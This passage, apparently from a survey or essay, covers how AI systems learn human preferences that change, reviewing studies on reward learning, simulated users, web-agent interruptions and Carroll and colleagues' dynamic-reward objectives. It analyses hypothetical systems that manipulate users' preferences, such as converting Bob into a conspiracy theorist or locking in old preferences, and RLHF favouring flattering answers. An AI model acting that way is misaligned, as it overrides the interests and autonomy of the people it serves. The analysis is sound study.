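By these scores, rehearsing forever earns 1.9 a day and going on to concerts earns about 1.0 a day. The assistant therefore books rehearsals for the rest of her life, and she gets −1 a day, the worst result possible. The paper proves that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough. The problem arises because what she wants is rarely available and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

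Marklund and colleagues also show how a learner could end up with such a reward function. In a common version of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they judge only what happens within each clip. But people may also judge the situation at the end of the clip. If they do, and each clip shows a single step, a learner with unlimited data recovers V, plus a constant, as the reward function. In the violinist's case, the assistant would get stuck in rehearsals even if the benefit of a concert only slightly outweighed the burden of a rehearsal. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful.

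There is less evidence from working systems. In a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top and stayed there. Its learned reward rose as it climbed, which is consistent with the learner having confused progress with success. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-situation example, and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases. They claim that the problem is widespread, which is reasonable to expect but which they have not shown.

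A learner can mistake a means for an end, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years while a routine lasts. In the earlier example, practising was worth 14 to the violinist before her injury, but only because it was likely to lead to concerts. A learner that stored 14 as the reward of practising would have predicted what she did each day well. It would not change that score when the surgeon's report arrived, so an assistant that relied on the score would keep booking practice sessions.

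When she stopped practising, the same learner would treat the change as noise or as a loss of taste, though she values concerts as much as ever. It also wouldn't suggest conducting, because it had credited the reward to practising instead of to music. Many changes in behaviour after strikes and house moves could mislead a learner in this way, since a route to work is mostly a means to an end.

### Separating goals from beliefs

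Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a learner that estimates reward and expected value separately. It assumes that a person scores each clip by the reward within it plus the value she attaches to its last moment:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The two-option formula then converts the difference between two scores into a probability. V represents the person's belief about what will happen next, which may be wrong.

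They tried this on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other thought it could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two people chose differently between clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards.

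Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square, because the person's beliefs about the future then cancelled out. Asking the violinist to choose between whole outcomes works for the same reason.

This method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because it assumes that people choose in a particular way. The assumption is more realistic than the usual one, and it does little harm if it is unnecessary. If people judge only what happens within a clip, the method can set V to zero and still find the right rewards. But each simulated person's beliefs stayed the same throughout, and few real people would make 15,000 comparisons. To handle a disruption, a designer could estimate one reward function with separate values of V before and after it. If that fitted much worse than two reward functions did, it would be some evidence that the person's ends had changed.

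### People who are still learning what they like

Suppose the violinist's tastes never changed, and she only found out during the year of her injury that she likes teaching. A fixed reward function would then be the right target, even though her behaviour changed completely. The learner would go wrong by assuming that she had known her tastes from the beginning.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study this case. A person repeatedly chooses among options and experiences the reward of each choice. A predictor sees her choices but not her rewards, and tries to work out her fixed reward function R*. It can succeed only if she improves somehow, so the researchers consider two assumptions about how. One is that she is a "no-regret" learner. Her regret after T choices is what she has lost by not choosing the best option, a*, every time:

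$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t) \big]$$

A no-regret learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The other assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own rewards that approach the true values.

If the person is a no-regret learner, a very simple predictor can find her favourite option by guessing that it is the one she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, a machine that acts on this guess has total regret at most 1 higher than hers, so it does about as well as she does but no better.

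No predictor is guaranteed to learn how much a person values the options she doesn't choose. Suppose she teaches music every day. She may love teaching and care for nothing else, or she may like everything equally and have no reason to switch. She has no regrets in either case, and the predictor can't tell which is true however long it watches. This matters most during a disruption, such as the music school closing, when an assistant needs to know her second choice and hasn't learned it.

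Boltzmann learners are easier to understand because they sometimes choose the other options, and how often they do so reveals how much they like them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a predictor can then recover the whole reward function by choosing the rewards that match her overall frequencies. Suppose she picks teaching over playing on 10% of the first 100 days, while she is still finding out about it, and on 90% of all later days. The true reward difference is 2.2. After 200 days the predictor thinks she is indifferent, after 1,000 days it estimates 1.5, and after 10,000 days it estimates 2.1. The early mistakes gradually stop mattering. (The guarantee is weak for options that she hardly ever picks.)

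London commuters don't obviously meet either assumption. Those who switched routes after the Underground strike had apparently been taking a slower route every working day. Their average loss wasn't shrinking, because they had stopped trying alternatives. A predictor that copied their last choice would also have chosen the slower route.

A more active machine could help such people. An earlier paper, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), studies a robot that can overrule someone who is still learning what she likes. In each round she asks for an option, the robot picks that option or another, and she experiences the result. The robot sees only her requests. If she already knows what she likes and only occasionally requests something else by mistake, the robot can pick whatever she has requested most often and will make only a limited number of mistakes.

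This strategy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she tries a new restaurant on a bad night and asks for her usual one from then on. The robot keeps booking the usual place, and neither of them finds out that the new one is normally better. Chan and colleagues prove that they can get stuck like this for ever. They also prove that the robot can prevent it by occasionally trying every option, less and less often, provided that she most often requests whatever has been best on average so far. Like an Underground strike, these deliberate trials expose her to options she would not have chosen herself.

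The researchers then simulated people who learned in various ways about four options over 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. One kind of simulated person usually picked whatever had worked best so far. She gained 2.1 points when the robot had the right model of how she learned, and lost 4.0 when it assumed that she already knew what she liked. A wrong model of learning could also do harm, and she benefited only from the right one. Nobody has a reliable model of how real people learn what they like, so the results support the general idea of modelling that learning more than they support any particular robot.

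In both papers the rewards stay fixed. If someone's choices eventually settle down, a designer can always say that the person was learning, even if their tastes changed, and no one can rule that out from the choices alone. In either case the averaging predictor would eventually match the settled choices, but it might take a very long time. If the violinist picked playing over teaching 90% of the time for twenty years, and has picked teaching 90% of the time since her injury, the predictor won't rank teaching first until twenty years after the injury.

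## Tests of preference learners on people and simulations that change

Researchers have begun to test preference learners on records of real and simulated people. These records are much shorter and messier than the record of the violinist's twenty-year career. When a learner predicts someone badly, the researchers have to work out whether that person changed or was never consistent.

### Who should get the kidney?

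Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight characteristics, such as number of children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who started, the researchers analysed only the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

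Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the characteristics favoured different patients. Twenty per cent is a lot, since someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from her usual answer only about 34% to 38% of the time, because whichever patient came up more often would count as her usual choice. As with attitudes to risk, people's answers vary a good deal even without disruption.

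Keswani and colleagues argue that these reversals were not just noise. People reversed themselves more often when they found the comparison difficult, considered more characteristics, or thought for longer. But noise could produce much of this pattern. In the two-option formula with β at 1, someone who favours a patient by 3 picks the other patient 5% of the time, and someone who favours a patient by 1 does so 27% of the time. A difficult comparison is one where the gap is small, so people should reverse themselves more often there even if their preferences never change.

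A better test would compare reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. If people contradict themselves as often after ten minutes as after a week, the reversals are not evidence that their preferences changed during the week. The study recorded both kinds, but its measure of stability combines them.

The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then applied the models from two sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. They measured how often the models agreed, beyond what chance would produce:

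$$\text{stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

For example, two models that agree on 80% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, have a stability of 0.6. Models fitted to sixty noisy answers would differ somewhat each time even if the person stayed the same. But the models differed more as the gap between sessions grew, which noise of a constant size would not explain. The correlation between stability and gap length was weak, at −0.12, but it is better evidence of change than the reversals are.

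The researchers divided people at the median of each measure to see who was changing. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied increasingly on the characteristic they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a short cut. A learner should follow the change only in the first case, but as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge, choices alone can't distinguish the two.

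Another 153 people were unstable on both measures, and the weights they gave to the characteristics seemed to shift a great deal over the study. However, the researchers measured this shift by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next. That total can never fall, and random errors in the fitted weights also add to it.

The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons, but their own results suggest this will help only to a limited extent. At the end of the study, people whose choices depended on very few characteristics still tended to report that several had influenced them.

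### Errors from noise and errors from change

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well learners could predict the participants' choices. For each person, they trained two neural networks on that person's answers, one of which used the two-option formula. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The formula-based network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For GPT-2 the difference was 5 points, but it made more errors than the other learners in every group.

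Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of a woman's preferences will get many of her answers wrong if she contradicts herself on a fifth of them. Error caused by assuming fixed preferences, by contrast, would grow as the training data aged, so the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones.

Among the people who were unstable on both measures, errors increased significantly with time when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and the increase fell just short of significance when they came from the second. But the increase was small. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted error rate started at about 14% for the most stable group and 24% for the least stable, and the least stable group's rate rose by only a few points over the rest of the study. Most of the difference between the groups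 was present from the start, which suggests that it came more from inconsistency than from changing preferences.

The study lasted only about eight days, and the researchers didn't disrupt anyone's life. A learner might do much worse over a year that included an illness or a lost job.

### A change partway through the questions

Researchers can date a preference change exactly if they simulate the people. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 of up to 50 questions. Some began to consider only the characteristic they had cared about most. Others went from considering one characteristic to considering all of them, and the rest gave the characteristics entirely new weights.

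The researchers compared random questions with two forms of active learning, in which the learner uses the answers so far to choose its next question. One picked the pair of patients for which the person's choice was hardest to predict. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair for which the answer should provide the most information. Both were more accurate than random questioning until the person's preferences changed.

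How well the active methods recovered depended on when the change happened and on the number of characteristics. With five characteristics, if people began considering only their most important one after 10 questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning again within ten more questions on average. After later changes, both active methods recovered more slowly and less completely. With ten characteristics and a change after 20 or 30 questions, they did no better than random questioning for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. They did worst with people who adopted entirely new weights.

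Part of the reason is that the learner gave every answer equal weight, with no indication that anything had changed. If the person changed after 30 questions, 30 of her answers are out of date by the fiftieth question, compared with 10 if she changed after 10. Random questioning has this problem too, but active learning also uses the outdated answers to decide what to ask next. After thirty questions about orchestras, it might keep asking the violinist to choose between very similar orchestras when she would now rather teach.

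The simulation also suggests that active learning works better with people who make random errors than with people who keep changing their minds about what matters. When the researchers added random error to each comparison, the Bayesian method remained more efficient than random questioning. When they instead varied the person's weights from one question to the next, active learning lost its advantage at almost every level of variation.

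### An agent that revises its own priorities

A learner that gives old answers full weight recovers slowly from a change. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) propose Dynamic Preference Inference, a system that relies on very recent experience instead.

The system pursues several objectives at once. In a maze, for example, it earns separate rewards for approaching the exit, saving time, avoiding hazards, saving energy and meeting a deadline. A set of weights that add up to one determines how much each objective counts. At every step, the system does the following:

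1. A neural network reads the last three situations and produces a belief about the right weights, in the form of a probability distribution.
2. The system draws eight possible sets of weights from that distribution.
3. For each set, it predicts its future return on every objective, and it keeps the set with the highest weighted total.
4. It chooses an action that suits its situation and those weights.

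In symbols, the third step is

$$\hat{\omega}_t = \arg\max_{\omega^{(k)}} \; \omega^{(k)} \cdot V(s_t, \omega^{(k)})$$

where $\omega^{(k)}$ is one of the eight sets of weights, $s_t$ is the current situation and V lists the predicted returns. During training, the network adjusts its belief, q, to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\omega \cdot G] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here G lists the estimated returns on each objective from recent experience, and $p_0$ is a starting belief that favours no objective. The second term keeps the system from moving far from that belief without good evidence. Two further training terms keep the weights in line with the returns and make the network's belief match the set chosen in the third step.

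This procedure leads the system to give more weight to objectives that are going well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects a return of 4 on energy and −2 on fairness. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 2.8, while weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give −0.2, so it chooses the first set and puts energy ahead of fairness. Cao, Quan and colleagues intend this effect. They write that one of the extra terms "discourages caring about objectives that are unattainable at the moment", and they cite Wrosch's research on giving up unreachable goals as an inspiration. The effect also seems similar to Elster's account of sour grapes, in which a fox stops wanting the grapes it can't reach.

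The system was tested in a maze and in a queue for food, where it could wait or push in. In the maze, a sudden event could cut the remaining time by 30%, add hazards, or double the energy that movement used. In the queue, a sudden event could add more people, slow the service, or reduce the system's energy. The table gives the share of attempts in which each system reached the exit or got the food.

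| System | Queue | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 10% | 1% |
| Weights set by a rule for each type of event | 25% | 0% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40% | 59% |
| One fixed reward for success | 47% | 61% |
| Weights updated continuously, with direct information about events | 49% | 63% |

In the eight steps after an event in the queue, Dynamic Preference Inference also earned more reward than the systems in the first two rows of the table. In a third test, with a simulated running robot, Dynamic Preference Inference succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 53% for a system that set its weights by rules.

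But a system with a fixed reward for success alone succeeded slightly more often than Dynamic Preference Inference in both the queue and the maze. It scored much worse on all the objectives combined, averaging −15 in the maze compared with the latter's 30, but it still coped with the events without revising its goal. Hurrying when time is short and moving carefully when energy is scarce are both means of getting out of the maze. The shifting weights therefore resemble changes in extrinsic preferences more than changes in what anyone wants for its own sake.

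The researchers programmed every event, and no people took part. The system also inferred its own priorities rather than those of a person it was meant to help. To help the violinist, it would need to replace its own returns with evidence of what she wants. If it applied its current rule to her recent successes, it might conclude that she didn't care about music just because her hand was in plaster.

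### Interrupting a web agent

People can also tell a machine that they want something different. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could handle such a message partway through a task on a website. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on realistic sites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered first request and a follow-up message, and the researchers checked them by hand.

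The follow-up was an addition, which supplied a missing detail; a revision, which corrected a mistake; or a retraction, which removed an unnecessary condition. It arrived 60% of the way through the sequence of actions that the agent had taken in an earlier, uninterrupted run. The researchers' counts give these success rates, judged by the user's final request:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
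|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

These models date from 2025, and newer agents would probably do better. In one typical failure, a user asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to a university, then added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the website's form and reported the times for the wrong journey.

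For comparison, the researchers ran the agents on the first request without the follow-up. Opus then met the final request in 13% of the addition tasks, 2% of the revision tasks and 30% of the retraction tasks. The retraction figure is higher because a result that meets the first request, with its extra condition, sometimes also meets the simpler final one. The researchers didn't test an agent that had the complete request from the start, so we can't tell how many failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task.

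Zou and colleagues report that Opus succeeded more often when the message came late (57%) than early (47%), and that weaker models showed the opposite pattern. These timing results also need checking, because the figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error.

The paper's title refers to users who change their minds, but its simulated users never do. The researchers required the first request and the follow-up together to mean the same as the original task, so each user wanted one thing throughout and described it badly at first. A learner with a fixed reward function could pass every test by treating the follow-up as better evidence of what the user had wanted all along. If the violinist tells her assistant to book Thursday's concert instead of Tuesday's, the assistant needs to change the booking but not its model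 of what she values. It would need to revise that model if she no longer cared for concerts, and she might not think to mention that.

In some newer tests, the simulated user has a reason for changing what they want. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice assistants with a user who wants information about charging first because the battery is low, or who withdraws a question because a relative has already answered it. Both are changes in extrinsic preferences, because new circumstances or information explain them.

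*HorizonBench* (2026) comes closer to preference change. It had language models take some of a simulated user's preferences, invent a life event that would change all of them, and state the new preferences. To check that the changes made sense, three people tried to identify the new preferences. The majority chose the intended answer in 87% of 60 cases, when guessing would have been right 20% of the time. But this also means that the simulated users change in ways that other people expect. Real disasters made people bolder in some places and more cautious in others, so a learner trained to predict the expected changes could easily have predicted the wrong direction.

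Records of real behaviour avoid invented stories, but they are harder to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, draws on a million records of people engaging with online content. It classifies 1,554 long-running patterns of interest, of which 77% were steady, 8% growing and 13% fading. Someone whose engagement with camera content fades may have stopped caring about cameras, or may only have bought one.

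### Teaching people to answer as the learner expects

All these tests measure whether a learner can adapt to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), instead tried to get people to adapt to the learner. They taught participants a scoring system in which each move subtracted a point, a coin added a point and reaching the destination added 50. Participants then compared short paths taken by a vehicle across a grid.

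Learners usually assume that people comparing two clips judge only the points earned within each, but people may instead prefer the path with better decisions, and so less regret. These criteria can lead to different choices, for example when one vehicle collects a coin while the other heads straight for a destination it doesn't reach before the clip ends.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing the answers:

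- They showed people each path's points or regret while they chose. With about 40 people in each group, both versions made answers fit the intended assumption significantly better. This isn't practical outside an experiment, because the designer would already have to know the reward function.
- They trained people to calculate points or regret, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training worked in the original game. When people moved to a new game, the training in points still had a significant effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because it had tired them.
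- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

The last two sets of results are less certain than they look because the groups were small. Each trained participant compared 50 pairs of paths, and the statistical tests treated the answers as independent observations. Ten people who each answer 50 questions provide much less evidence than 500 people who each answer one, because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

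Making people's answers fit the learner's assumption better also didn't guarantee a better reward function. Most of the interventions helped the learner find a reward function that led to good play, but training people to count points made the results worse in the original game. Even after people were trained to count points for the new game, their answers fitted the points assumption less well than untrained people's answers fitted the regret assumption. Designers might do better to change their assumption than to retrain people.

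Such methods can measure preferences or create them, depending on what people have in mind before they are asked. In the grid game, they come closer to measuring them. The researchers gave everyone the same scoring rules, so there was a correct reward function to recover, and they tried to change only how people used it to answer. Questions about enjoyment and about good decisions can both have true answers. The violinist may hate her hand exercises and still think they are a good use of an afternoon. Asking about each separately could stop a learner from mistaking a means for an end.

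Outside the game, nobody gives people a scoring rule. Some psychologists believe that people often have no settled view about, for example, how to weigh price against quality. If so, a question that stresses immediate outcomes may help create the view it is supposed to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people overrode their own judgements because they knew their answers would train a machine. Researchers could check for such effects by asking a neutral question a month later, or by testing whether the learned reward function predicts what people do when nobody is asking. If it predicts only their answers to the question they were trained on, the designers have taught people a way of answering.

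A change in the interface can also look like the effect of a disruption. Suppose an app asks the violinist every week which of two activities she enjoyed more. In the week she hurts her hand, its designers change the question to which was the better use of her time. Her answers may change sharply, and you couldn't tell from dated records of her choices whether the injury or the new question was responsible.

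## The formal problem of which preferences to serve

Suppose an assistant knew exactly how the violinist's preferences had changed. She loved playing above everything until her injury, and she has preferred teaching ever since. To plan her next year, the assistant would still have to choose which preferences to serve, because the old and new ones call for different plans. More observation wouldn't help, because the assistant already knows what she wanted and when.

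Micah Carroll and colleagues study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to protect her health by refusing any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier wish or her present one. It may also have helped change her mind, if it had learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than urging them to eat well.

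### A model in which the reward function can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has a whole family of them, and the person can move from one to another:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\} \rangle$$

- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as whether the violinist has a concert this week.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states she can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
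- A is the set of actions open to the machine.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world and the violinist move to a particular new pair of states after the machine takes action $a_t$. This term allows the machine to change her.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score she would give to that step if she were in cognitive state θ.

Each reward function assigns a reward to every step, including steps that occur while the violinist is in a different cognitive state. Before her injury, for example, she could have said what she thought of a future in which she taught all day and enjoyed it.

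A policy, π, is a rule by which the machine chooses its actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. A policy is optimal for θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of $R_\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could reach:

$$\nexists\, \pi \;\text{ such that }\; \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\text{ for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

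If the violinist wants her rent paid on time both before and after her injury, an assistant that only pays her rent doesn't have to decide which preferences to serve, but an assistant that plans her career does.

Because θ includes beliefs, the model doesn't separate intrinsic preferences from extrinsic ones. A commuter's θ changes whether she learns that a route is quicker or comes to love the view. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call a new belief a new reward function, but they doubt that reward learning can fully separate the two. They also assume that the machine has every $R_\theta$ and T, which no real machine does. This strengthens their argument, because the ambiguity remains even with all that information.

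### Adding up satisfaction as it happens

In the paper's main example, a system chooses each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next day, and a day without them returns him to his natural state. His scores for a day are:

| | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

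Many designers would want to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it. This is the real-time reward objective, which scores each step by the cognitive state Bob is in at the time:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

If the system never shows Bob conspiracy theories, it earns 10H over H days. If it shows them every day, it earns −100 on the first day, while Bob still has his natural preferences, and 100 on each day after that, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two days, never showing them earns more, 20 versus 0. Over three days, showing them earns more, 100 versus 30, and the gap grows with H. For three days or more, the optimal policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although natural Bob would object to every day of it.

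Maximizing real-time reward can even override a preference that a person's past and future selves share. Suppose she scores inaction at 5 and some intrusive action at 0. After the intrusion her mood improves, and she scores inaction at 25 and the intrusion at 20. In both moods she prefers inaction by 5 points. But over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while nine intrusions followed by one step of inaction earn 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Adding these scores requires the large assumption that scores from different cognitive states share a common scale.

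Carroll and colleagues test the rule that the system should always serve a person's natural preferences with the example of Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. If it does so anyway, she becomes energetic and wants nudges, even for the times when she is tired. Diana's case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's, so someone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone can't express that as a single rule about scores and transitions.

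### Serving the preferences a person started with

Another option is to judge every step by the person's initial cognitive state, $\theta_0$:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

A system with this objective gains nothing by making someone easier to please, because it never counts their later scores. It may still change them, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate the life and score each step of it at −10.

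Suppose Derek initially scores each year as a poet at 10 (an invented figure) and each year of his present life at 0. By those scores, twenty years of poetry total 200, so the assistant gets him writing and keeps encouraging him long after he has come to loathe it. It would do the same even if he later scored each year of poetry at −1,000. Serving someone's initial preferences can therefore make their later life arbitrarily bad by their own later standards.

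The initial-reward objective can also lead a system to undo a preference change it didn't cause. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. From then on, it scores showing him conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Carroll and colleagues add a small chance that he shifts back to his natural state. If he does, he will score conspiracy theories at −100, but the system will still score them at 100, so it will show them to him and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist.

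They call this reward lock-in. The system doesn't have to aim to keep Bob as he was, because acting on his old scores is enough to reverse the change. An illness, a strike or an earthquake could shift someone's preferences in the same way. An assistant that had learned the violinist's preferences before her injury might keep scheduling rehearsals and playing recordings of her old concerts in the evenings until she wanted to play again.

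Frequent relearning would help in some cases. If the system relearned Bob's preferences at every step and planned to satisfy them, it would leave him alone after the random shift. But if nothing shifts him, relearning only confirms the lock-in, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system never does anything. They call the resulting development of the person's cognitive state its natural evolution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy π* leads to a different development:

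$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This definition includes accidental side effects. A system that changes people only as a by-product of something else still counts.

The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Favours making her easier to satisfy |
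| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Gives the system a free hand to change her; converting Bob is optimal even over one day |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Locks in old preferences, or leads to misery like Derek's |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Can't help her improve on her natural course; still makes Derek a poet |
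| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Rules out planning; still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
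| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reachable reward function. Among these policies, the system picks one that can't be improved on under any of the reward functions without doing worse under another. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar test for nudges, that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

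ParetoUD forbids converting Bob, because natural Bob objects, but it can still allow influence when a person's possible selves agree. Taylor, another of the paper's characters, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all consider indecision the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. *Constructive Alignment* argues that robustness of this kind makes alignment trivial unless designers add assumptions about how to evaluate preference change. This claim is too strong for Taylor's case, but it is fair for anyone whose earlier and later selves disagree as sharply as Bob's.

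Some of these objectives resemble current training methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to optimising real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. In RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it, which resembles final reward and may favour answers that flatter or mislead them. Learning a reward model once and then training a chatbot on it over long simulated conversations would be close to optimising initial reward. These matches depend on simplifying assumptions, for example that the system can identify a person's cognitive state. Without them, the learned reward function would arbitrarily mix the preferences of many people in different cognitive states.

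### Longer horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive in a broad class of cases if the horizon is long enough. In these cases, the world has finitely many states and no randomness, and the person has two possible reward functions. She starts with $\theta_0$, moves to $\theta_\Delta$ only if the system takes a particular action, and can't move back.

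Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run if the system follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. The world starts in $s_0$ and is in state s′ just after the influencing action, and $\Pi_0$ is the set of policies that never change the person. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_\Delta) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

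for some positive ε, then every optimal policy changes her once H is large enough.

In words, if she would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could ever be without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will change her. It pays the cost of changing her once and collects the gain at every later step. A change that costs 1,000 and brings an extra 1 a day is worth making over any period longer than 1,000 days. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is much the same.)

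Shortening the horizon removes some influence incentives and creates others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, but readers lose trust in the website only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will favour it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A system's effective horizon can also be hard to determine. Suppose engineers train a recommender to choose the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session, and keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy that maximises viewing time over the whole session, even though it picks one video at a time.

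### An injury as an outside shock

A disruption usually changes people without any influence from the system. The paper by Carroll and colleagues covers this only in passing, through Bob's random shift, so the following example and its numbers are invented.

The violinist has had an assistant since before her injury. She came to prefer teaching during her year away, and her hand has now healed. In each of the next ten years, the assistant can leave her diary alone or fill it with orchestral work. If it leaves her alone, she teaches and has her new preferences the following year. If it steers her back to the orchestra, she has her old preferences the following year. She scores each year like this:

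| | Left alone to teach | Steered back to the orchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from before the injury | −5 | 10 |
| Preferences from after the injury | 6 | −8 |

The objectives then recommend different plans:

| Objective | Best plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Steer her back | Her old preferences give this 100 over ten years, against −50 for teaching |
| Real-time reward | Steer her back | One year at −8 and nine at 10 make 82, against 60 for teaching |
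| Final reward | Steer her back | She ends with her old preferences, which score the ten years at 100; if she ends as a teacher, she scores them at 60 |
| Natural shifts reward | Leave her alone | Without the assistant she would have her new preferences, which give teaching 60 and the orchestra −80 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave her alone | Steering her back would alter how her preferences develop |
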